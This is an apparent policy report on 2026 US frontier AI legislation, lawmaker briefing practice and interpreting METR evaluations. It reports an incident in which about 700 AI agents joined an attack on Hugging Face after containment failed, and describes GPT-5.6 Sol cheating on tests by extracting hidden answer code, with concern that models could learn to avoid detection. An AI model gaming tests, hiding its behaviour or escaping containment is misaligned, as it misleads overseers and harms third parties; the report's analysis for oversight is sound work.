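Nobody has published the Senate draft, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes its contents, citing an unnamed Senate aide and unnamed lobbyists. They said the draft would create a "duty of care", which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the company's products. Negotiators were still arguing about how the government could block the release of an unsafe model and what role the courts would play. Klobuchar confirmed only that she wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models.

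| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft, as unnamed sources describe it | Show on request that they are taking reasonable precautions | The government could block a release, and the company could challenge it in federal court |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Publish risk information and report serious incidents; larger developers also need audits, and the largest need continuous outside assessment | The commerce secretary, by temporary emergency order |
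| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down; report incidents within 15 days | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Kennedy's bill | Have a kill switch | The company |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists; never release superintelligence | Nobody would need to, because the law itself would forbid it |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic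 risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

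Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone optimistic about AI curing diseases could therefore accept quite a large risk. The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which looks like a mistake because developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power as training becomes more efficient, and some of those models would fall outside the law.

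The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It therefore might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would probably have suited that case better, because it lists loss of control as a reportable incident and extends its emergency orders to models that a company uses only internally.

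Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a more modest step, which was to have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. For *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) obtained a letter in which they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

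Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went the furthest. According to Crowell & Moring, their bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Some current models might already qualify if any one of these abilities were enough, since Lehane wrote that AI was already accelerating parts of OpenAI's research. But if a system had to meet every criterion, developers could argue for a long time about whether theirs did.

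### The case against a new law

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued that AI companies could regulate themselves and slow down without the government telling them to. He called the warnings about extinction overstated and said a moratorium would make the United States lose its advantage over China.

Johnson's argument is strongest against the Sanders and Casar bill. An American pause would not bind Chinese developers, and if they caught up, Washington would have less influence over how anyone builds the most dangerous systems. The argument is much weaker against requiring audits and incident reports from a few very rich companies, which would probably slow them only slightly. The FRONTIER Act falls in between, because an emergency order could stop a leading American model for months while its Chinese rivals carried on.

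There is also some evidence for self-regulation. Lehane says OpenAI has slowed or stopped development on safety grounds before, and the company admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. But it did so after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, which happened because OpenAI's containment had failed.

Trump objected on different grounds, saying the government already has criminal and regulatory powers over these companies. Hacking is already illegal, but those laws mostly apply after someone has done harm, and they weren't written for attacks that no person intended. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to write the first standards, some of which Congress could then turn into law. This has practical appeal because the companies know most about what is feasible, but it would also let them decide what the law requires of them.

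Some Democrats had doubts too. One senior committee member, whom Solender does not name, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring "extreme predictions" to Congress usually damage their own credibility.

### The election and the lame-duck session

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, so many respondents may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than loss of control over AI.

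A September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, asked about AI more directly and found that 64 per cent of Americans thought it was developing "too fast", according to an Associated Press article that WPXI carried in early December. That result shows unease, but people can hold this view without supporting any particular bill, and the poll came in the same month as the loudest warnings.

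Lieu still hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the new Congress began on 3 January. On 9 November he told Bloomberg Government that it "can be done in a lame duck session". On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Trahan changed her mind about preemption. On 19 November she published a summary of a new FRONTIER Act that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. A week later there was still no bill text, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. On 24 November the Russian newspaper article *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026), citing Obernolte, reported that House Republicans hoped an AI bill from the summer would pass before January. That bill would set up a federal centre for AI standards with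 $100 million a year. This doesn't match the FRONTIER Act, so the bill was probably another part of Obernolte's package.

The Senate talks did not revive in time either. By about 20 November Cruz was hoping for common ground "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The three senators had apparently not introduced their bill by early December, and no frontier safety bill seems to have had a markup after the election.

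The annual defence bill was the obvious place for a late addition, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cites unnamed people who said congressional leaders had agreed to add three AI measures. All three deal with exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and none would require developers to test models or report incidents. The leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so even these measures were not certain.

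### Which stream was missing

| Period | Problem stream | Policy stream | Politics stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early July | Concern about hacking skills, but no major incident | A discussion draft from June | Missing: the White House prefers voluntary reviews |
| Late July and August | A serious incident with an independent investigation | Two House bills with full texts | Missing: no hearing for either bill, and Congress is away |
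| 8 to 16 September | Very strong | Full texts in the House; no public text for the favoured Senate bill | Divided: Thune and Cruz are interested, while Johnson and Trump are opposed |
| 29 September | Still strong, but the accord offers an excuse to wait | Missing in the Senate, where negotiators cannot agree | Missing |
| Early December | Strong, with the election as evidence of public concern | Unsettled: Trahan is rewriting her bill | Missing until January, and uncertain after that because of the veto |

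Some of these entries are judgement calls. One could say that the policy stream was ready in September because the FRONTIER Act existed, or that it wasn't, because the most powerful senators were working on something else. But the politics stream was never ready, so if a window needs all three streams, the one Lehane described was probably never fully open. Peters said in July that the window was closing, and Lehane said in September that it was open. Both were asking Congress to act, and advocates have a reason to say that time is short whether or not it is.

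### Why no bill passed

When Coxon's warning spread, the House had only four working days left before a recess that would last until after the election. But the Speaker largely decides how the House uses its time, and he planned to use some of those days for a narrow bill on data centres.

The lame-duck session gave Congress more time, and it used some of it to pass a large and controversial law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Act speeds up permits for energy and other projects, and requires new data centres to plan how they will cover any extra electricity demand. Senators had introduced it only in September. It passed the Senate by 62 to 33 on 20 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). Trump signed it two days later, according to Neenan's *Trump Signs Bill to Speed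 Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026). A lack of time therefore better explains why Congress had passed no AI safety legislation in September than why it still had not done so by December.

Two senators from each party had jointly written a text for the permitting bill. The AI talks had produced nothing comparable, and Cruz gave that as his reason for the delay. His explanation deserves serious consideration because he gave it on the record and it reflected badly on his own negotiations. But it explains only the delay in the Senate. In the House, a complete bill with sponsors from both parties had been available since July, and its Republican author could not get a hearing.

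Preemption may have kept the senators from agreeing. According to an unnamed lobbyist and a Senate aide, the part of the draft that involved the courts would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. But neither Cruz nor Klobuchar has publicly blamed preemption for the standstill, and Gold's report of 11 September describes a broader argument over how strict the bill should be.

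The dispute can be narrowed. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have preempted all state laws on AI development. By July, they had narrowed the clause to laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Roll Call reported that the FRONTIER Act kept the June draft's three-year limit, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office doesn't include one. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that supports mandatory audits, had criticised the June draft, but in a statement on the website Capitol Releases she praised the narrower clause and called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The election then gave Democrats a reason to hold out for more, and the disagreement widened again.

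Trump's opposition probably mattered most. He had said publicly that new rules were unnecessary, so a Republican who voted for them would have been defying him weeks before an election, over a bill he would probably veto. Congress did finish the permitting bill, which he wanted. Johnson's resistance is hard to separate from Trump's, since each made the other's position easier to hold.

The chip measures show that White House reluctance isn't always decisive. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill. A year later Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to a larger bill, although the administration had itself approved some sales to China. This was partly because of a scandal about Nvidia's links to a company suspected of supplying restricted chips to China, over which Nvidia's chief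 executive briefly lost his job. The scandal seems to have been a focusing event that came when the chip bills were already written, party leaders wanted them and the larger bill was certain to advance. It also helped that restricting China's access to chips, unlike restricting American models, fits Johnson's argument about keeping ahead.

Two comparisons aren't enough to determine which obstacle mattered most, and the obstacles reinforced one another. Senators have less reason to finish a difficult text if they expect the House to ignore it and the president to reject it.

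The new majority will remove only some of these obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats will need at least four Republicans. They will also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, which would take about 11 Senate Republicans and 31 House Republicans if every member voted. Preemption of state laws is probably the most valuable thing Democrats could offer Republicans in exchange, but Trahan and Lieu have both moved towards offering less of it since the election.

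## How a briefing is prepared and delivered

An AI safety bill in the next Congress will need votes from Republicans who have many other subjects to follow. Many of them will probably form their view of AI risk from a few short private meetings, or from an aide who attended one. Few people who give such briefings describe them in public, but two have done so at length.

García Martínez of ControlAI had met at least 70 parliamentarians by May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures. Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, which he describes in Akash and hath's written dialogue, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Wasil was working at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, but the trip was his own idea. Before going, he consulted 10 to 20 people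 in AI governance. Most had never spoken to a congressional aide, and one told him not to go. Some people already in Washington feared that clumsy newcomers would weaken their own efforts.

The two accounts agree on a lot, but they aren't fully independent, because García Martínez had read Wasil's and recommends it.

### Choosing whom to see

García Martínez was slow to find parliamentarians already interested in AI, so she started writing to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. Wasil sent a short mass email to aides who worked on technology, explaining what CAIS did and mentioning that he was helping to answer a federal consultation on AI accountability. He doubts he could have got so many meetings on any other subject, since AI was in the news and few offices had anyone who understood it.

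When officials don't reply, García Martínez keeps writing, because she thinks their inboxes are full and success depends on her email being near the top at the right moment. She says nobody has been angry with her for this and some have thanked her, though any who were annoyed may just not have replied.

The offices that are easiest to visit may not have much influence. Wasil mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. One reader, who had tried similar work in 2018, complained that his account never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader argued that the least powerful members are the easiest to see, and that their aides take as many meetings as possible to make visitors feel heard. This is a harsh generalisation, and the reader admitted not knowing how Congress makes AI policy, but the FRONTIER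 Act's failure to get a hearing supports the point about committees. Wasil agreed with that point in his reply, adding that a bill also needs at least one committee member who treats it as a priority. A briefer with time for only 20 meetings should probably spend most of them on the committees likely to receive the bill.

### Preparing for the meeting

Boston University (2019) advises its researchers to look up a legislator's background, committees and past bills before a meeting. In the UK, anyone can search Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for what a member has said on a subject. This research saves the briefer from explaining what the official already knows, and it may turn up a relevant promise. When García Martínez met Labour politicians, for example, she could ask them to keep their party's commitment to put the government's AI Security Institute on a legal footing.

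She had expected party to matter more than it did. In her experience, how a meeting went depended more on whether the politician had studied computer science, worked on a related law or had a child in the technology industry. She gives every party the same message, partly because politicians talk to one another and would notice if it differed.

Most of García Martínez's meetings had two briefers. The American Physical Society's *Effective Meetings with Policymakers* advises teams to agree beforehand on who will speak when and who will cover which points. One person can also watch the official while the other talks. García Martínez watches for when a parliamentarian writes something down, and keeps her own notes brief because her frantic writing once made someone uneasy.

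### The opening and the explanation

Wasil usually opened by asking whether the aide had any questions about AI. Most aides preferred him to start, so he introduced himself, outlined his ideas for regulation and paused.

García Martínez is more careful about the order of her points. She first shows the parliamentarian a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. The parliamentarian reads the names, sometimes with surprise, and the conversation can move on to why these people are worried. If García Martínez opened by saying herself that AI could cause human extinction, the natural reply would be "How so?", and she would have to prove a startling claim with no scientific standing of her own. CAIS organised the statement, and Wasil, who helped draft it, began citing it in his meetings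 as soon as it came out.

A briefer can name serious people who hold a view, but that doesn't show the view is correct, and a company lobbyist can bring a different list. The names are most useful for getting the official's attention long enough to explain the reasons for the view.

A briefing should start with more basic concepts than most experts expect. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) quotes an American advocate whom a district office director had asked for help explaining what a data centre is. García Martínez replaces technical terms with descriptions, and she explains how developers make AI systems before mentioning systems that scheme against their developers.

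Her other rule is that the official must be able to repeat the argument. A politician who supports a campaign must defend that choice to voters, colleagues and reporters when the briefer isn't there, and one who has forgotten the reasons will probably keep quiet. One of her lines is that AI is "grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model acquires most of its abilities by learning from data, and its developers cannot tell what it will do by reading its inner workings. The line also corrects the common misunderstanding that an AI system that misbehaves must be following an engineer's instructions.

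A slogan this short leaves things out, including the fact that developers deliberately shape how their models behave. The briefer should mention this too, because a well-prepared company witness could embarrass an official who doesn't know it.

Boston University suggests making two or three key points per meeting. A commenter on García Martínez's first post passed on stricter advice from civil servants, which was to make one point, or two at most, and explain it as if to a 12-year-old.

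García Martínez also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them. An opponent must then argue either that those rules are too strict or that AI is different. The argument that AI is different is stronger than she allows, because engineers agree on how to test whether a bridge will bear a load, but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. A law requiring proof of safety might therefore amount to a ban. ControlAI would accept that result, since it wants to prohibit superintelligence, but an official who only wanted sensible safety rules might not.

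She brings polls and press cuttings to show that voters care. In a YouGov survey that ControlAI helped to design, 87 per cent of UK respondents wanted developers to prove that AI systems were safe before releasing them. Few people would probably tell a pollster that they prefer unproven systems, so the figure is little evidence of how much inconvenience or expense voters would accept.

### Objections

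Some parliamentarians suspect that company bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that independent scientists give the same warning, that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up valuable shares to do so. This answers the charge of hype well, though the people giving the warning could be sincere and still be wrong.

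Some people at a briefing have used a chatbot and found it unimpressive. The briefer answers with real examples of worrying behaviour, which have become much easier to find since the attack on Hugging Face. If someone assumes that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to deceive people, she explains that deception may simply be an effective way to reach its goal.

One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. She suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Most people will admit that they don't, but the briefer still has to explain why a regulator would do better. Others are defeatist and ask how governments could control advanced AI when they can't even remove videos of suicides from the internet. She agrees that nobody can uninvent a technology once it is released, and says this is why governments should act before then.

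Congressional aides often asked Wasil how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. García Martínez answers the China question by saying that racing to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. That leaves open what an official should do if China races anyway. ControlAI therefore asks for a worldwide ban that would cover China too, but the official may doubt that anyone could negotiate or enforce it. Someone asking only for audits can answer the aides more easily, because an audit doesn't have to slow a company down much.

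Sometimes the right answer is "I don't know". García Martínez thinks officials trust people who admit the limits of their expertise, partly because so many of their visitors sound certain about everything.

### The ask, the document and the follow-up

The ask is the specific action a briefer requests from an official. A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to say, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then she has mentioned possible actions much earlier. American University tells researchers to make their goals clear at the start and that it's fine to ask for something. Boston University's examples of asks include introducing a bill, opposing an amendment and organising a hearing.

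Many aides asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation. He didn't, and he came to believe that offices would have taken him more seriously if he had. His critic on the forum said that aides dislike hearing about a new problem from someone who expects them to invent the solution. The Center for AI Policy, which Wasil later helped, started work on a model bill. Two of its staff discuss this work and their meetings with more than 50 congressional aides in *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

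The briefers also need to agree among themselves what they would give up. García Martínez gives the example of a campaigner who prefers a carbon tax but thinks tradable permits would also work. The campaigner can offer to accept either and save the argument for something that matters more.

The document that briefers leave behind should fit on one page. The aide may have to explain the proposal to a legislator who wasn't in the room, and a single page makes that easier. CAIS's response to the federal consultation ran to more than 20 pages, and Wasil wished it had been much shorter. Halfway through his trip, he started carrying a printed page that described CAIS and its main proposals, and he would do so from the start if he were doing it again. García Martínez also brings recent newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

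She tries to end each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested, and asks for an introduction if she has trouble reaching that person. APS recommends sending a thank-you message, with any extra material, within a week. Wasil wrote to everyone once the consultation response was finished and sent personal messages after the best meetings. He thinks most of the trip's value came from the minority of aides who later sent him questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work on proposals.

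Both briefers warn against taking politeness for agreement. Officials have little reason to tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time, and may want to stay on good terms with the organisation. A better sign of agreement is an action that takes some effort or puts the official's reputation at risk, such as sharing an unfinished draft, sponsoring an event or taking a public position. By this standard, Wasil's results were modest. About one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted roughly four aides, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill.

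### Half an hour with a sceptic

Suppose two researchers meet in January 2027 with a Republican aide on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the FRONTIER Act. The aide thinks the attack on Hugging Face resulted from one careless test and that the White House accord has dealt with the problem. The researchers ask only that, if the committee takes up a new version of the bill, it keep the clause that lets outside assessors see the largest developers' unredacted records.

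| Minutes | What the researchers do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Say who they are, who funds them and what they want | The aide can stop wondering what the visit is for |
| 3–7 | Ask what the aide thinks of the bill, and listen | The real objection may not be the one they prepared for |
| 7–12 | Show that OpenAI first blamed one autonomous agent, while METR later found that about 700 had joined in | The aide can check a published finding without having to trust the visitors |
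| 12–15 | Explain that developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so someone has to study the records to learn what it did | The aide can repeat this to a member of Congress in two sentences |
| 15–23 | Answer questions, conceding that the safeguards were off and the model was unreleased | A sceptic who knows these facts will stop listening to anyone who hides them |
| 23–27 | Show the clause and ask which words the aide's boss could not accept | An objection to the wording is more useful than polite interest in the idea |
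| 27–30 | Hand over one page, ask who else on the committee covers AI, and leave on time | The aide probably has another meeting |

The hardest question will probably be why the country needs a law, given that METR investigated without one. The researchers can answer that another company might refuse to cooperate, and that a company can abandon a voluntary accord. They should not claim that the clause would have prevented the attack, because access to records mainly helps people understand an incident afterwards.

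García Martínez might object that this plan never mentions extinction, because she thinks briefers who believe in that risk don't help officials by concealing it. In 2023 Wasil listed loss of control among other dangers and seldom dwelt on it, but he later wished he had stressed it more. In the comments under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he adds that he now sees more interest in discussing sudden jumps in capability and AI systems that automate AI research. The researchers don't need to raise extinction in a half-hour briefing, because the clause is worth having even if extinction is very unlikely. But if the aide asks how bad things could get, they should say what they believe.

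### ControlAI's results so far

ControlAI advocates a fixed policy goal rather than advising lawmakers on their options. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone, and more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports 125 supporters by 5 May, after more than 160 meetings. ControlAI says it has also briefed the prime minister's office. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and politicians could see that people they trusted had already signed.

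The American programme began in mid-2025 and is at an earlier stage. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices. By June 2026, ControlAI reported that it had given more than 100 briefings to members and staff and had helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials.

British supporters have used Parliament to press the issue. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. He had drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, July 2026)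 describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as leading the push for that recognition through ControlAI.

### How much the briefings explain

ControlAI's success rate seems to have risen. In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had backed the campaign. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the figure at about one in two. The briefers may have improved with practice, but parliamentarians briefed later also had more colleagues to follow and more alarming news to read. García Martínez mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development as outside causes.

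By May the rate of signing after a briefing was 48.5 per cent, excluding politicians who signed without a meeting or before one began. At that rate, the roughly 160 meetings would account for about 78 signatures, even if each had been a first briefing with a different parliamentarian. More than 40 of the 125 supporters therefore probably signed in some other way. Lgonza estimates that emails from constituents alone produced only five to ten signatures, so many of the others may have followed colleagues. This fits García Martínez's account of how support spread, but it also means that the total number of signatures divided by the number of meetings is not a good measure of how persuasive a briefing is.

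The politicians who accepted a meeting with ControlAI were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored several emails. Nobody has compared them with similar politicians whom ControlAI did not approach, so we can't tell how many would have taken the same position from reading the news alone.

Lgonza tries to fill part of this gap by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and finds that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast, at about 94 a year. Lgonza and a co-author disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded and ControlAI could comment on their draft. The calculation also starts in December 2024, whereas García Martínez says the team began briefing parliamentarians and asking for their support in September. Starting in September lowers the rate to about 75 a year, still well above the roughly 45 a year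 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza considers the closest match. But all eight are well-known campaigns on other subjects, so the comparison can't show what British politicians would have done about AI without the briefings.

A signature is also a weaker commitment than it may look. The first sentence of ControlAI's statement says that prominent people have called extinction risk a global priority, which a signatory can accept without agreeing with them. Signatories also say that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. They could do so without supporting a ban on superintelligence, and the statement doesn't mention the licences for training large models that García Martínez described to a reader as ControlAI's policy in 2025. Even so, politicians and aides had wrongly told her at the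 start that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

Only 93 of the 125 supporters sat at Westminster. About half of those were in the Commons, or roughly 7 per cent of MPs. Ministers hold most of the power over legislation, and ControlAI has seldom met them. Lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

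The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, but it is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them.

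## Turning test results into evidence lawmakers can use

METR's count of about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face is easy to repeat in a meeting. Most test results are harder to pass on, because their numbers mean little without the method. Before an official uses a result in a speech or a bill, an adviser should be able to explain what the researchers measured, under what conditions, how uncertain the result is, and which policies it does and doesn't support.

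### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and estimates how long skilled people need for each one, usually by timing them. A model then attempts the same tasks. It tends to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β were 1, the model would have a one-in-four chance on a task three times as long as its horizon.

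In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

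| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer key as doing the work, but counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating is a compromise, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

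METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

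A campaigner for strict rules could summarise these results as "Independent testers found that OpenAI's model can do nearly seven weeks of work on its own." The conversion from 270 hours to weeks is accurate and appears in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. But the summary leaves out the cheating and the 50 per cent failure rate. It also confuses the amount of human labour a model can replace with the time it can work unsupervised. One of the measure's main authors corrects this mistake at the start of a January post for METR (2026).

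An industry lobbyist could say, "The model managed only 11 hours, and the testers admit their numbers are unreliable, so there is no sign of danger." The lobbyist would be treating the lowest estimate as a maximum, although the interval around it extends to 40 hours, and presenting the failure to measure the model reliably as reassuring.

A fair summary would read, "METR could not reliably measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol is at software tasks because the model cheated so often. Depending on how METR scores the cheating, the model completes half of tasks that take a person about 11 hours, or half of tasks that take over 270 hours. Other evidence suggests it is not far ahead of its rivals. None of this evidence shows whether it could do a particular job."

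The result supports giving outside testers access to a model's reasoning and to records of how it behaves inside the company, both of which helped METR here. It also counts against using a time horizon as a legal threshold. If a bill set the limit at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under METR's standard scoring and above it under the other two methods. Officials also could not treat less cheating in the next model as proof of progress. METR says it might then worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

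### What the trend can support

Time horizons were imprecise even before GPT-5.6 Sol. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had only about 230 tasks, and in March METR (2026) estimated that using other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent.

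The growth rate is much more reliable than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. An official can therefore say with some confidence that AI models complete much longer software tasks than they did two years ago, but has little reason to quote the newest model's exact horizon.

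Even a reliable trend needs careful wording. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend also covers only the kind of task METR sets. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it is almost no guide to whether AI will replace workers, because a computer can score every task and mistakes are penalised in few of them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

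These are good objections to forecasts about jobs but weaker ones to concern about hacking, because an attacker can try to break into a network many times and may need to succeed only once.

METR responded to some of this criticism in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds longer tasks and some that need judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

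Sometimes an official can't check the evidence at all. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers. A senator who repeats "twice as fast" is relying on METR's judgement and should say so. The same report mentions Anthropic employees who guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. A careless briefer would choose that number, although METR treated the guesses as very weak evidence.

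### A biology trial with nine successes

By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but officials can't infer from that score what an amateur could do in a laboratory with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks both groups worked on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

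Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to a more than twofold rise. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

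The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. It suggests that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 per cent of novices could finish a task without AI, about 14 per cent would finish it with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 7 per cent or as high as 26 per cent.

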